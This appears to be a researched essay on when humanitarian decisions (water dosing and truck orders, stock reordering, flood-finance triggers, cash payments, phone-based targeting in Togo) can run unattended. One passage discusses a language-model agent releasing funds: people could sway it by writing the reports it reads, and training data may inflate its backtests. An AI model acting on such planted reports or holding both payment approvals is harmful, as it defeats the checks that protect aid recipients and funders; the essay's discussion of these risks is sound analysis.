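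Researchers at the same institute built the Safe Water Optimization Tool (SWOT) to set a better chlorine target for each site. Field staff measure chlorine at a tap, then measure it again hours later in the same water, stored at home. One model fits a decay curve to these pairs of measurements. A second, a group of neural networks, estimates the chance that chlorine in the stored water will fall below 0.2 mg/L. The tool uses both models to set the chlorine target at the tap.

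The developers tested the tool in a camp in Bangladesh where Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical aid organisation, supplied water to 83,000 people. *Proof-of-concept evaluation at Cox's Bazar of the Safe Water Optimization Tool* (Ali, De Santi and colleagues, 2025) reports that they trained the models on data from July to September 2019 and tested them on the next three months. The tool set a chlorine target of 0.85 to 1.05 mg/L. When tap water met that target, 90% of households still had protection after 15 hours, compared with 35% when it met only the usual target. The chlorine decay curve explained 50% of the variation in the first three months but only 23% in the next three, and Ali and colleagues concluded that the tool needs regular retraining.

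MSF staff received the chlorine target but did not consistently reach it at the taps, so the overall share of protected households did not change. *Low-cost technology for safe drinking water* (Grand Challenges Canada, 2026), an assessment prepared for one of the tool's funders, reports this correctly in one passage but wrongly claims in another that coverage in the camp rose from 35% to 90%. Those percentages compare water at two chlorine levels, not the camp before and after staff received the target.

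In *Evaluation of the Safe Water Optimization Tool to Provide Evidence-Based Chlorination Targets*, Heylen, String and colleagues (2024) found that the share of households with protected water at Kyaka II, a refugee settlement in Uganda, rose from 8% to 42% where trucks delivered it and from 23% to 35% where pipes did. Some of the rise may have causes other than the tool, because there was no comparison group and the trucked water was also clearer in the second round. The tool had predicted 65% for the piped system after 12 hours of storage, although many of the samples had been stored for longer.

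The interviews help explain the gap. Oxfam's operators dosed each batch by hand, without a scale to weigh the powder, and some spoke of frequent errors. Median readings at four monitoring taps ranged from 0.01 to 2.1, although all four had the same target of 0.7 to 0.8.

In *Using the Safe Water Optimization Tool (SWOT) to support WASH Standard 2.2*, Brown (2026), a member of the SWOT team, describes operators who set the chlorine targets and adjust the dosing themselves. A person acts on the tool's output at every site. This is the right arrangement for the target, because too little chlorine leaves water unprotected and too much can drive people to unsafe sources that taste better. A new target is needed only when the season or the water source changes, so a water engineer has time to spend an hour examining it.

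Letting the software set the target on its own would have gained almost nothing in either settlement, because the hard part was putting the right dose into the water. Dosing is the better candidate for automation. Amin, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Field Trial of an Automated Batch Chlorinator System*, tested automated dosing equipment at two shared wells in Bangladesh.

### Two errors in the same order

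Suppose 6,000 people arrive in the invented settlement and nobody adds them to the population figure. The system still orders 30 loads, or 300,000 litres, which gives each of the 26,000 people 11.5 litres.

The system divides 300 cubic metres by 20,000 people and gets 15 litres each, so its own records show nothing wrong. Measuring consumption doesn't help either, because people can't draw more water than the trucks bring. The tanks were empty every evening before the newcomers arrived, and they still are. A model trained on past consumption would estimate that 300 cubic metres is exactly enough. Sphere warns planners not to divide delivered water by population, and recommends household surveys, observation and discussions with residents instead.

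How long the error lasts depends on who notices it and whether they can report it. An attendant at the taps would probably notice longer queues on the first day. If the attendant has nobody to tell, the error may go uncorrected until the next population count, perhaps a month later. Under UNHCR's 2015 draft, staff would report monthly on the litres available but measure the litres that households collected only once a year. Upande's *Off-grid sensors in a refugee camp*, another supplier's page, says that checking camp water systems usually depends on staff rounds or complaints.

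At 11.5 litres, everyone would still have enough to drink and cook, so most families would cut back on washing. The amount of extra disease would depend on soap, toilets and crowding, but Sphere names inadequate water, in quantity and quality, as the underlying cause of most public health problems in crises. The average is also optimistic because it assumes equal sharing. If the original residents reach the taps first and take their usual 15 litres, the newcomers get nothing and must drink from any stream or pond they can find.

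In the other error, the sensor sticks at "full". Trucks fill the northern tank before dawn on Tuesday, and the sensor sticks at that level. By evening 4,000 people have emptied the tank, but the reading is still "full", so the system orders nothing for Wednesday. The taps run dry on Wednesday morning, about a day after the fault.

Residents notice at once, and a technician could find the cause within hours if somebody answers their calls. Until then, people rely on the water they stored at home. UNHCR's draft called for at least 70% of households to have storage for 10 litres per person in an emergency, which means many families would have less than a day's supply and some would have none. People who ration their water past the normal storage time would still be drinking it after the chlorine is gone, because the operator chose the dose for that time. The system would repeat the error every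 evening until someone corrected it.

The same fault is harder to see if the software adds up the five readings and drivers share the loads evenly. The total order falls from 30 loads to 24, and each of the 20,000 people gets 12 litres. No tap is dry on Wednesday morning, so the error could go unnoticed for as long as the uncounted arrivals stay.

### Limits that would have caught them

A floor of 15 litres per person is an obvious safeguard, but it has to be set in fresh deliveries, whatever the sensor reads. A simpler version fails in both cases. With the arrivals, the system divides by the wrong population and calculates that it has met the floor. With the stuck sensor, the system counts 60 cubic metres that are no longer in the tank.

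The settings below are invented and assume that a load costs $80. An organisation would base its own settings on its records and test them before allowing any unattended order.

| Operating limit | Setting | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Five fresh loads a day to each tank | Contain a false "full" |
| Ceiling | 36 loads a day in total | Stop a mistyped population or a duplicate order |
| Daily change | At most six loads up or three down | Catch a fault that affects several tanks |
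| Spending cap | $80,000 a month | Catch acceptable orders that add up |
| Second data source | Delivery record for each load, and the hour each tank ran dry | Find stuck sensors and uncounted people |
| Safe default | 30 loads, six per tank, for up to two days | Keep water coming when readings stop |

With this floor, the northern tank loses one load instead of six when the sensor sticks, and its users get 12.5 litres each instead of nothing. If the tank really is full, five drivers have to wait or go home and the organisation wastes up to $400, which is worth risking to avoid leaving 4,000 people without water.

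If all five sensors stick at once, the floor alone would let the order fall to 25 loads, but the limit on daily change holds it at 27 until a person has checked. The limit allows larger increases than reductions because an unnecessary load costs $80, while a missing one leaves people short of water. Without the floor, a persistent fault could still cut the order by three loads a day until it reached zero.

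The $80,000 monthly spending cap should alert a person as soon as the projected bill exceeds it, rather than block further orders. Thirty loads a day cost $72,000 over a 30-day month. At 36 loads a day, every order is within the ceiling, but the $80,000 runs out on day 28, so blocking orders would cut off the water for the last two days of the month. The minimum delivery should continue even if nobody answers the alert.

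A second data source helps only if it can be right when the first is wrong. UNHCR's sensors in both trucks and tanks in Uganda could support a simple check, because a truck that unloads 10 cubic metres should add 10 cubic metres to the tank. If the tank level stays the same while trucks unload or taps run, there is a fault. But the supplier's figures are 300 sensors and seven gateways, or about 43 sensors per gateway, so one power cut could stop data from dozens of sensors, including both the truck and tank sensors needed for a check. A paper delivery note is still available during a power cut, but the contractor who writes it has a reason to exaggerate.

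The time a tank runs dry is the best sign of uncounted people. If 20,000 people used to empty the tanks in ten hours, 26,000 drawing water at the same rate per person would empty them in under eight. The evening reading is zero in both cases, so the system has to record when the tanks ran dry.

When the readings stop altogether, a standard order that a person has set and reviews every week is safer than repeating the last order, which may have been a mistake, or ordering nothing, which is the worst response. The standard order must not go out automatically, because the readings may have stopped when fighting cut the power, and the trucks would then be heading towards the fighting. A dispatcher should first confirm that the road is open.

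On a given evening, the limits would sort orders like this:

| Situation | Who decides |
|---|---|
| 28 loads, and all the readings agree | The order goes out unattended |
| One tank reads "full", and the level has not moved all day | Five loads go to that tank unattended, and a technician inspects the sensor |
| No readings since noon | A dispatcher confirms the road, then the standard 30 loads go out |
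| A corrected population of 26,000 needs 39 loads | 36 go out unattended, and a person deals with the missing three |
| The contractor has trucks for only 24 loads | A person chooses how to divide the water |

Having a person check every 28-load order would fail the review test.

### When there is not enough water

In the last two situations, the system can no longer give everyone 15 litres. Topping up tanks can be routine when water is plentiful, but when water is short, the order becomes a choice about who will not get enough.

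Suppose only 24 loads are available for the original 20,000 people. Two goals that both sound reasonable would lead an optimiser to different deliveries. If the goal is to keep as few people as possible below 15 litres, it sends six loads to each of four tanks and none to the fifth, so 16,000 people get 15 litres and 4,000 get nothing. If the goal is to make the smallest share as large as possible, everyone gets 12 litres. By the first measure this is the worst possible result, because all 20,000 people are below the minimum.

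A water coordinator might reject both. If the fifth tank serves an area with cholera cases and no other source, the coordinator could give it all six loads and leave the other 16,000 people with 11.25 litres each. If one of the other tanks supplies a clinic, the coordinator might choose differently again. The software may have no data on cholera cases, other water sources or clinics. Even with perfect data, someone would have to decide how much hardship to accept in four places to prevent disease in the fifth.

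People should decide in advance how to divide water during a short emergency, as they do when they set the water level for a flood siren. If a contractor cancels six trucks at four in the morning, waiting for a meeting could leave everybody without water. An equal share per person is a sensible rule for the first day but a poor one for a month, because people's needs and their other sources of water differ, and nobody can list all the relevant circumstances beforehand.

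Another objection is that a coordinator may favour the site with the loudest leader or the best-connected officials, while a formula treats every site alike. Favouritism is a real risk, particularly where refugees and the host community compete for water. Sphere asks aid organisations to serve both equitably to avoid conflict. Starting from equal shares reduces the risk, because the coordinator must then give a reason for any departure. But handing the choice to a formula shifts the favouritism to whoever writes its goal, and fewer people will notice it.

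A shortage can also begin without anyone cancelling a truck. After the 6,000 arrivals, the settlement needs 39 loads but the fleet can carry only 36, or 13.8 litres per person. Each request to fill a tank still looks like an ordinary top-up, but an extra load for the north now reduces the south's supply. The test for a routine order must therefore cover every site that shares the same trucks, wells and budget. The person who takes over should also be able to look for more water, such as by hiring another tanker, before deciding who will get less.

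### Stock orders and delivery routes

Stock reordering uses much the same arithmetic over a longer period. A common rule is to reorder when stock falls to daily use times delivery time, plus a reserve. If a store issues 2,000 water-purification tablets a day, delivery takes 20 days and the reserve is 10 days' use, it reorders at 60,000 tablets.

A wrong stock record has the same effect as a stuck sensor. If theft or unrecorded issues have left 20,000 tablets where the record shows 70,000, the system won't reorder, even though the store is on course to run out in ten days. A storekeeper who counts the boxes every week has time to find the error and arrange a rush delivery, so the system can place small repeat orders unattended, within a ceiling that also allows for expiry dates. As with water, a person should decide how to divide the last 20,000 tablets between two camps, because that is not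 reordering.

The World Food Programme (WFP) uses a planning tool called SCOUT for much larger decisions. In the WFP article *Does artificial intelligence hold the key to ending hunger?*, Beltrami and Anthem write that SCOUT supports decisions on what food to buy, where and when to buy it, and how to store and deliver it. They credit it with saving $2 million in Western Africa in 2024 through longer-term planning of sorghum purchases and deliveries. This is WFP's own figure, and they do not explain what the costs would have been without the tool. They write that AI should not replace the human element, but they do not say who signs the final order.

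Even if SCOUT's forecasts are excellent, a person should compare the plans for buying a season's grain and choose one, rather than just approve the cheapest. A programme might reorder tablets every week, but it buys a season's grain only a few times a year, so careful review costs little compared with the purchase. The cheapest plan might also rely on one port or one supplier, or buy so much in a local market that prices rise for the families who shop there.

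Automated route planning can save a lot, but its errors can be much worse. Dumanska, Pavlova and colleagues, in *Financial risk & customs control in humanitarian water logistics*, describe WaterWayfinder, an app that helps coordinators plan water deliveries in two regions of Ukraine. Its developers report that, in a pilot, it cut delivery times by 32% and fuel costs by 22% in Zaporizhzhia compared with planning by hand. They report reductions of 24% and 15% in Kherson, where drones forced drivers to take detours.

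Dumanska and colleagues also warn that data from Kherson are often sparse or unreliable, so the software has the least information about the roads where a bad route is most likely to kill a driver. A practical division of work is for a security officer to decide each morning which roads are open, and for the software to arrange the stops on those roads without further approval. If the fastest route uses a road the officer has not listed as open, the software should plan around it and leave the officer to decide whether to open it.

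## Releasing money when a forecast crosses a threshold

A payment ahead of a flood can cost a million dollars and can't be recovered once families have spent it, whereas a wrong water order costs a few hundred dollars and can often be corrected after the next evening's reading. Yet some aid funds already release money ahead of floods with little or no human decision on the day. According to Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026), aid organisations activated anticipatory action plans 146 times in 54 countries that year and released almost $120 million, or about $820,000 each time. The National reports that this is less than 0.5% of all aid funding.

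### From a river forecast to a payment

Start Network, an international network of aid organisations, runs a fund called Start Ready that covers floods in Pakistan. The network's *Anticipatory action for floods in Pakistan* describes how the fund works.

The process begins with a hazard model from JBA, a flood-modelling company. Each day, the software combines river-flow forecasts from a European public service with flood maps to estimate where the water will go and how deep it will be. It then overlays those estimates on population data to calculate how many people are likely to be flooded, up to ten days ahead.

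The second step is to set the trigger, the measurable condition that releases the money. Planners first work out how often floods exceed a given size. Suppose floods in a district reach 10,000 people every second year and 40,000 people one year in five. A trigger at 40,000 people would fire about once in five years. Planners call this interval the return period. If the budget is fixed, a trigger that fires more often has to pay less each time. Start Network's *Start Ready Structuring Report* (2023) lists £750,000 in the 2023–24 pool for a Pakistani flood expected once in 3.5 years, and up to six payments of £60,000 for heatwaves expected every other year. Planners also have to specify which forecast counts, for which area, how many days ahead, and whether one forecast above the threshold is enough.

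The plan then sets out the agreed activities, which must fit into the time between the forecast and the flood, and the money set aside for them. The Red Cross calls its version of such a plan an early action protocol. PreventionWeb's *Financing the forecast-based early action protocols* divides the costs into yearly readiness, supplies bought once and stored in advance, and the early actions themselves. Only the money for the early actions is released when the trigger is met. The Zimbabwean's *Zimbabwe Drought Early Action Protocol summary* (2023) reports that the Red Cross fund approved 182,440 Swiss francs for readiness under Zimbabwe's drought protocol and held back 366,878 until the trigger was met.

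The fifth step is to release the money. On 25 August 2025 several forecasts in a row put the number of people at risk in Pakistan above the agreed threshold, and Start Ready released £500,000. In the last step, a fund like this pays aid organisations, which buy shelter kits, hire boats or send cash to households. In Pakistan they helped 54,000 people.

GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash, is piloting a scheme in Nigeria and Bangladesh in which the cash is the early action. NetHope's *AI Supported Triggers for Cash Transfers, GiveDirectly* describes how the charity combines Google's flood predictions with local knowledge to pay households before the water arrives. NetHope, a technology alliance of aid organisations, credits the approach with better targeting and faster response, but it is a partner in the work and the scheme is still a pilot. The AI does the forecasting. A forecasting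 model that learns from data can still feed a fixed-rule trigger, which lets anyone check whether the forecast crossed the threshold. JBA is also a partner in the GiveDirectly scheme, so two separate programmes may depend partly on one company's flood models, and a fault in those models could affect both.

### How automatic three funds are

The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) is the largest funder of anticipatory action. By mid-November 2025, it had committed $124.7 million to 25 plans in 20 countries (CERF, 2025). The Red Cross money comes from the Disaster Response Emergency Fund, run by the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC). IFRC's *Disaster Response Emergency Fund annual plan* states that IFRC releases pre-agreed money automatically once a trigger is reached. Anticipation Hub's *Learning from the Start Ready humanitarian pooled fund* describes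 Start Ready as automatic too, but the three arrangements differ.

| Fund | What is automatic | Who can stop it | A named case |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERF | The agreed sum becomes available once forecasts meet the thresholds | CERF's account names nobody; in Haiti, the national weather unit confirms the forecast | Cuba, October 2025: $4 million activated within four minutes |
| Red Cross protocols | Release of the pre-agreed money | Unclear; a 2025 review asked for guidance on who may activate when the formal trigger has not been met | Nigeria, Kazakhstan and Greece: the hazard came each time, but two of the three activations were late |
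| Start Ready | A daily comparison of forecasts with thresholds, and an alert | Start Network staff, who verify that the conditions are met and approve the release | Pakistan, August 2025: £500,000 before the flood peaked |

Start Ready requires human approval, but staff check only whether the agreed conditions have been met, a question with a right answer. They do not reconsider whether Pakistan deserves the money, and the check can be short. CERF took four minutes to go from threshold to activation, but agencies still had to get tents and water tanks to eastern Cuba.

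Hurricane Melissa, the storm behind the Cuban activation, allows a rough comparison between releasing money by rule and by discretion. Haiti's plan activated on 21 October and Cuba's on 24 October, five days before the storm reached Cuba. Jamaica had no CERF plan. UN analysts warned on 23 October that the storm would be historic there, but CERF released its $4 million for Jamaica only after the storm made landfall on 28 October. CERF says the early warning still got the money released several days sooner.

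The Jamaica Red Cross did get money in advance, and people made the decision to release it. IFRC (2026) reports that it reviewed, approved and transferred the funds within 24 hours, using a short procedure introduced in June 2025 for imminent disasters. This was not an early action protocol, so it isn't evidence of how fast those are. It shows that a human decision can be quick when the form is short and someone is ready to read it. Start Network's other fund, the Start Fund, also relies on discretion. *Start Fund to support anticipatory flood response in Guatemala* (2025), a British government notice, explains that the fund's members decide on each alert together and receive money within 72 hours. In Cuba, 72 hours would have used up three of the five days.

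### When a forecast is worth acting on

Forecasters use a simple test, the cost-loss rule, to decide how likely a disaster has to be before acting makes sense. If an agency acts, it spends the cost C for certain. If it does not act, there is a chance p that disaster strikes and causes a loss L that the action would have prevented. Acting is the better choice when p·L is greater than C, or

p > C / L

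L is only the avoidable loss. It includes cattle that a family could have moved with the money, but not a house that the flood will destroy regardless.

Suppose each activation costs $1 million and prevents $3 million of loss if the flood comes. The agency should then act whenever the chance of a flood is above one in three, even if the flood will probably not happen. At a 40% chance, each payment is the right decision even though six in ten will be false alarms.

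The river's record covers 100 seasons, with 20 floods:

| | Flood | No flood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger fired | 15 | 9 | 24 |
| Trigger did not fire | 5 | 71 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

A flood followed 62.5% of the time when the trigger fired and in 6.6% of seasons when it did not. The first rate is well above one in three and the second is well below, so the rule supports releasing money when the trigger fires and holding it otherwise. Automatic release prevents $45 million of loss (15 floods at $3 million each) and costs $24 million (24 releases at $1 million each), for a net gain of $21 million.

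Suppose a person now reviews each activation and stops four of the nine false alarms but also, by mistake, one of the 15 activations for real floods. That leaves 19 activations, 14 of them hits. The value of the review depends almost entirely on how long it takes.

| Arrangement | Activations | Floods caught | Saved per flood caught | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay every season | 100 | 20 | $3m | −$40m |
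| Automatic release | 24 | 15 | $3m | $21m |
| Human check, instant | 19 | 14 | $3m | $23m |
| Human check, with delay | 19 | 14 | $1.8m | $6.2m |
| Perfect forecast | 20 | 20 | $3m | $40m |

The slow check does badly because cash that arrives as the water rises comes too late to hire a truck to move the grain. If the delay reduces the saving by more than about $143,000 per flood, or 5%, the reviewer does more harm than good. Even a reviewer who blocked the payments for all nine false alarms and for no real flood would net only $12 million with the same delay.

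Whether a person checks the forecast before money is released should depend on how much warning it gives. In Guatemala in 2025, CERF's drought plan activated on 24 July because forecasts showed too little rain for September to November. Taking a day to check that forecast would do almost no harm, so the "instant" row of the table is the closer match and a person should check it. The "delay" row is closer when a hurricane is days away or a river is rising overnight.

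The agency can also release part of the money at once, for steps that take time and waste little, such as hiring vehicles, while a person checks the forecast. If the first part is a quarter of the total, each activation that the reviewer stops costs $250,000 instead of $1 million. With the same reviewer and no delay to the early actions, the net result is $21.75 million, slightly better than automatic release. The Red Cross fund introduced a similar arrangement, the immediate release of 25% of a requested sum after a check of eligibility and compliance (IFRC, 2025).

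These results depend on the accuracy of the numbers used to calculate them. No aid programme has observed its trigger over 100 seasons, so planners usually run the forecast model on past years and count how often it would have been right or wrong. Real activations are few. IFRC's *Pilot phase Review* (2025) covers the simplified Red Cross protocols. National Societies had activated five of these by June 2025, and the hazard followed in three cases. Three out of five is close to the invented river's 62.5%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, a range that includes both excellent triggers and ones that lose money.

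The saving is even harder to measure. CERF cites an estimate by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization that each dollar spent early returns up to seven dollars, which is the top of a range. A planner who treated it as the average would, under the rule, act on any flood with a chance above 14%, a far lower trigger than at three to one, and would pay for a lot of false alarms. False alarms may also do harm beyond the wasted money, since people who have moved their animals for nothing may not move them next time.

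### When fixed triggers fail

African Risk Capacity, an agency of the African Union, sells governments drought insurance that pays out according to a computer model of rainfall and crops. Malawi bought a policy for the 2015–16 season. The rains were poor, the government declared a disaster in April 2016, and more than six million people needed food aid. But the model estimated that only about 21,000 people were affected, so no payment was due. An investigation found that the model assumed a slow-ripening type of maize, while most farmers had planted a faster one, which needs rain at different times. With the maize type corrected, the model showed that a payment was due, and African Risk Capacity agreed in November 2016 to pay about $8 million, seven months after the disaster declaration.

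The mistake in 2016 was an assumption about farming, so a person checking the output would have found correct arithmetic and a plausible number. The best time to find the mistake was before planting, when any local agronomist could have told the modellers what farmers were going to plant. A yearly human review of a trigger's assumptions may therefore do more good than a human sign-off on its output.

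Jamaica's catastrophe bond, which is also often described as a failure, paid nothing after one damaging hurricane but paid in full after another. The World Bank issued the bond for the country in 2024. Investors put up $150 million and earned interest, and they would lose some or all of the money to Jamaica if a hurricane met set conditions. The main condition was air pressure at the storm's centre, because lower pressure generally means a stronger storm. In July 2024 Hurricane Beryl passed just south of the island and did serious damage, but the pressure did not fall far enough inside the areas the bond defined, so Jamaica received nothing from the bond. In October 2025 Hurricane Melissa struck as a Category 5 storm and met the conditions for the full payment.

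The bond worked according to its terms both times. After Beryl, many Jamaicans saw ruined roofs and a bond that did not pay, and it was no comfort to them that the pressure reading was accurate. Jamaica's other insurance did pay after Beryl. A lower threshold or a second layer of cover for weaker storms would have addressed the problem, but either costs more. Even the full $150 million was less than 2% of the damage from Melissa, which the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank estimated at about $8.8 billion.

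Both schemes pay after the event, so neither is anticipatory action. They belong here because they share its central weakness, which is that the measured quantity may not match the actual suffering. Insurers call this basis risk.

A trigger can also be correct but release money late. Start Network's *Somalia Start Ready & ARC Replica Drought Response Summary Evaluation Report* (2024) says that a committee of experts identified a risk of famine during a drought in late 2022. The $3.38 million insurance payout came in March 2023, when drought and worsening hunger crossed the pre-agreed thresholds, and the project reached people between April and July. Of the three Red Cross activations that were followed by the hazard, two also happened much closer to the event than planned.

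### Should experts be able to overrule the trigger?

The Malawian and Somali cases are a good argument for letting experts decide. People on the ground know things that no model contains, such as what farmers planted, which bridge is down or where the army has moved. Some crises also have no usable forecast. The Centre for Disaster Protection's *Beyond parametric* points out how hard it would be to design one trigger that captures all the natural hazards the Red Cross fund responds to. Epidemics and sudden flight across a border are even harder to capture. CERF itself acts on judgement when it has to. In May 2025 it paid for flood preparations in South Sudan based on forecasts, outside any formal plan, and its partners moved supplies before the roads flooded.

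But discretion takes time and invites pressure. A minister may not want a disaster announced before an election. An agency head may expect more blame for a false alarm, which has a known date and cost, than for help that arrives a week late, which looks normal. Committees can be slow even when everyone means well. The evaluation of Start Ready found that efforts to include more people in decisions had in some places affected the timeliness of action. Malawi did eventually benefit from human judgement, but only after months of investigation.

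Fixed triggers still leave some room for politics. A committee of nine decides how to divide Start Ready's money among countries. For the 2023–24 pool, members asked for more than £14 million when less than £5.5 million was available, and no threshold could help a country that was left out. But the committee argued about this in the quiet months, with all the applications in front of it and no flood response waiting on its decision.

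The best arrangement probably gives experts more power to add activations than to block them. They should be able to add one when the trigger has not fired, because this delays nothing that the trigger has already started. On the invented river, suppose an expert panel catches two of the five missed floods and raises one false alarm. If it acts in time, it adds $3 million to the net result. If it acts late and saves only $1.8 million per flood, it still adds $600,000. This power needs its own budget and a named holder. Start Ready set aside £100,000 in 2023–24 for cases where the model failed to fire, a tiny amount compared with the £7.26 million of cover it offered.

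The power to stop an activation should be narrower. While preparations are under way, a duty officer could have a few hours to halt a release for reasons on a short list: the data feed is faulty, fighting has reached the district, or the people have already left. Doubt that the flood will come should not be on the list, because the trigger was set with that doubt in mind and the officer is unlikely to improve on it in a few hours.

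### People decided beforehand

Automatic release seems to break the rules for grave decisions, including SAFE AI's rule that a human expert must evaluate any output whose errors would be costly. In the invented river example, a wrong release costs $1 million, and CERF activated $4 million in Cuba within minutes.

Releasing money automatically mostly doesn't conflict with human choice, because people make the choice earlier. The UN's humanitarian chief endorses each CERF plan in advance, including its trigger, activities and budget. Start Ready's members have to state that funding will go "for these actions, in these places" (Government Actuary's Department, *Start Ready*, 2022). The simplified Red Cross protocols took an average of 205 days from submission to final approval. People therefore have months to consider the decision, longer than a duty officer would have when the forecast crosses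 the threshold. The system then carries out that decision, much as a flood siren does.

The argument holds only as far as the earlier decision reaches. Four conditions mark the edge of it:

- The trigger is a measurement that anyone can check, from a source the plan names.
- The plan fixes the sum, the activities and the area, so the system has nothing left to choose.
- The approval expires. CERF usually endorses a plan for two years at first, and a Start Ready pool lasts for 12 months.
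- The situation is still the one that people had in mind. If the district has changed hands in a war, nobody has decided whether to send money there.

The Red Cross review recommends a change that could weaken the third condition. It would extend the simplified protocols from two years to five, to match the full protocols and give National Societies more flexible timelines. But assumptions can go out of date, as those about Malawi's maize did, so a five-year protocol should still have its trigger checked every year.

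Several triggers firing together can also force a choice that nobody made in advance. Start Ready promises more than it holds, because not every disaster will happen in the same year. In 2023–24 it offered £7.26 million of cover from a pool of £4.53 million, and its modellers put the chance of running out at 1.6%, with reinsurance as a backstop. But droughts and floods aren't always independent. In June 2026, as it prepared for El Niño, the UN's humanitarian coordination office reported that five drought plans backed by $21 million had triggered, in Chad, Mauritania, Guatemala, Honduras and El Salvador (OCHA, 2026). CERF is looking into insurance for years in which most of its plans trigger. The triggers don't determine which country goes without if the money runs short, so automatic release should stop at the fund's limit and a person should make that choice.

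None of this justifies letting a language-model agent release money at its own discretion. An organisation might give an agent access to weather reports, news and the fund's account, and instruct it to pay out if severe flooding looks likely. As with a forecast threshold, software would move the money without anyone approving the payment, but nobody would have decided beforehand what "severe" or "likely" means, which reports count, or how much to send where. The agent would decide all of this at the time, and might decide differently if the same facts were worded differently.

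The organisation also could not test such an agent the way planners test a trigger. Planners can run a flood model on the rainfall of 1998 without giving it any information about the flooding that followed. A language model's training data probably includes accounts of those floods, so it might do very well on old seasons and badly on the next one. Its stated confidence is also a poor substitute for p in the cost-loss rule. People who want the money could influence the decision by writing the reports the agent uses, which is much easier than changing a river's level.

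An agent can still help with a fixed trigger by collecting local reports that suggest a missed flood and passing them to the expert panel, or by drafting the activation notice. It should not supply the number that the trigger compares with the threshold. If a storm bulletin gives wind speed in knots and the plan uses kilometres per hour, an agent that copies "100" without converting it records a 185 km/h wind as 100 km/h, and the trigger does not activate. A direct data feed with fixed units avoids this.

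### Releasing the fund, approving the list and sending the payments

"The money was released automatically" can describe three different things, and the case for automation covers only some of them.

| Decision | Question | Who answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Release the fund | Has the agreed condition been met? | People in advance; software can carry it out on the day |
| Approve the payee list | Are these the right people, amounts and accounts? | A named person, mostly before the season |
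| Send the payments | Does the payment file match the approved list? | Software can compare the two; authorised people instruct the bank |

A fund that releases money to an aid organisation by mistake has some chance of recovering what is unspent, because it knows the organisation and has a contract with it. If the organisation then pays 8,000 households from a wrong list, it can't decently ask them to give the money back. A forecast can show that a district will flood, but not which of its families should be on the list. Staff may choose them by visiting, or software may choose them from phone records, as in Togo. Either way, a person has to answer for the list because it leaves some families out.

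Accountants have long divided the steps of a payment among different people so that no one person can invent a payee and pay them. Under the 2013 edition of the UN's Financial Regulations and Rules, a certifying officer confirms that a proposed payment fits its purpose, the budget and the rules. A different person, the approving officer, verifies that the certified payment is in order before it enters the accounts. Neither may do the other's job, and an approving officer may not sign for the bank account. Two people must sign each instruction to the bank, on paper or electronically. Certifying authority is personal and cannot be delegated. These rules bind the UN Secretariat, while NGOs and UN agencies with their own boards have their own versions.

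The rules allow automatic triggers, because nobody in this chain has to make a new decision about whether a flood is coming. But they don't allow an organisation to give software an officer's authority. If one agent had both officers' logins, every payment would still carry two names, but a single error could pass both checks. This could also happen with two separate agents built on the same model, since they may well make the same mistake. No software should be able to both send money and draw up or change the payee list.

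On the invented river, an activation of $1 million might include $100 for each of 8,000 households, or $800,000. Besides checking the total, the software has to compare every line with the approved list and stop if one differs, because somebody who replaces 50 account numbers with their own steals $5,000 without changing the total. Another common fault occurs when the connection breaks after the bank receives the file. The confirmation gets lost, and the software sends the file again. The households then receive $1.6 million unless each payment carries a unique number and the bank pays each number only once.

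Human approval of the recipient list need not delay payment if most of it happens before the season. Start Network's members in Bangladesh built a database of recipients and ran practice activations so that they could move faster when the warning was short. If an officer approves the list in the dry months, only new arrivals, deaths and changed phone numbers remain to be checked when the trigger fires. If there is no time for that, the organisation can pay the approved names first and deal with the changes the next day.

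Transferring the money may take longer than any other step. The evaluation of Start Ready found delays in transferring funds, and international organisations had to pay for activities with their own money until the transfers arrived. Small local groups often have no reserves to do this, so a faster trigger helps them little until bank transfers are faster too. A practice run with a few real one-dollar payments would show where the delays occur.

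## Choices about who is helped and who is put at risk

A flood forecast can trigger funding for a district, but somebody still has to decide which families receive it. Somebody also has to decide who gets a clinic's last bed, or whether to use the only road to a village when it may have landmines.

People in a settlement can share the burden of a water shortage, but a family left off a cash list bears its loss alone, often for as long as the programme lasts. The loss can be fatal if the family has nothing else to live on. The agency's reports still look normal, because it makes the same number of payments and spends the same sum whichever families are on the list.

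Some of these choices would remain even with better data. For example, a programme with money for one more household might have to choose between a widow and two children who eat one meal a day and a nearby family of eight who eat slightly better. Exact income figures for both households would not show which to help first, because that depends on whether aid should go to the worst-off, reach the most people or do the most good per dollar. A model can accurately predict which household best fits the aim its designers chose, but its accuracy is not evidence that they chose the right aim.

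### How Togo chose households by phone

Togo launched an emergency cash programme called Novissi in April 2020, when lockdowns stopped many people from working. It first paid about 510,000 people around the capital, mainly informal workers. The government then worked with GiveDirectly to extend the programme to the rural poor, but had no register of poor households and no census since 2011. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues helped design the method for choosing recipients, which they describe and evaluate in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022).

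Software used satellite images to estimate the wealth of every 2.4-kilometre square in Togo. The government used those estimates to pick the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas.

The second step ranked people within them. Interviewers surveyed 8,915 phone subscribers in September 2020, and the research team used the answers to estimate how poor each one was. A machine-learning model then linked those estimates to patterns in phone records and gave every active subscriber a poverty score. Such records show who called or texted whom, when, for how long and through which tower, as well as how much mobile data people used (*Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy*, 2024).

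To apply, people dialled a number from a basic phone and entered their voter ID. Those who were registered to vote in one of the 100 cantons and scored below the cut-off qualified, and received the money in a mobile-money account. In the first phase, women received $22.50 a month and men $20. According to *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021), the programme with GiveDirectly ran from November 2020 to August 2021 and paid hundreds of thousands of people. Registration, eligibility and payment were all handled digitally, so individual applications appear to have been processed unattended, under rules that officials had set.

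The rural programme had enough money for 29% of people in the eligible areas. Aiken and colleagues therefore measured each method's exclusion error, the share of people who should receive aid, here the poorest 29%, that the method would miss. They also simulated a national programme.

| Method | Error, rural programme | Error, simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
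| Everyone in the poorest prefectures | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| People who spend least on their phones | 68% | 60% |
| The poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Informal workers, as in the first phase | 78% | 76% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
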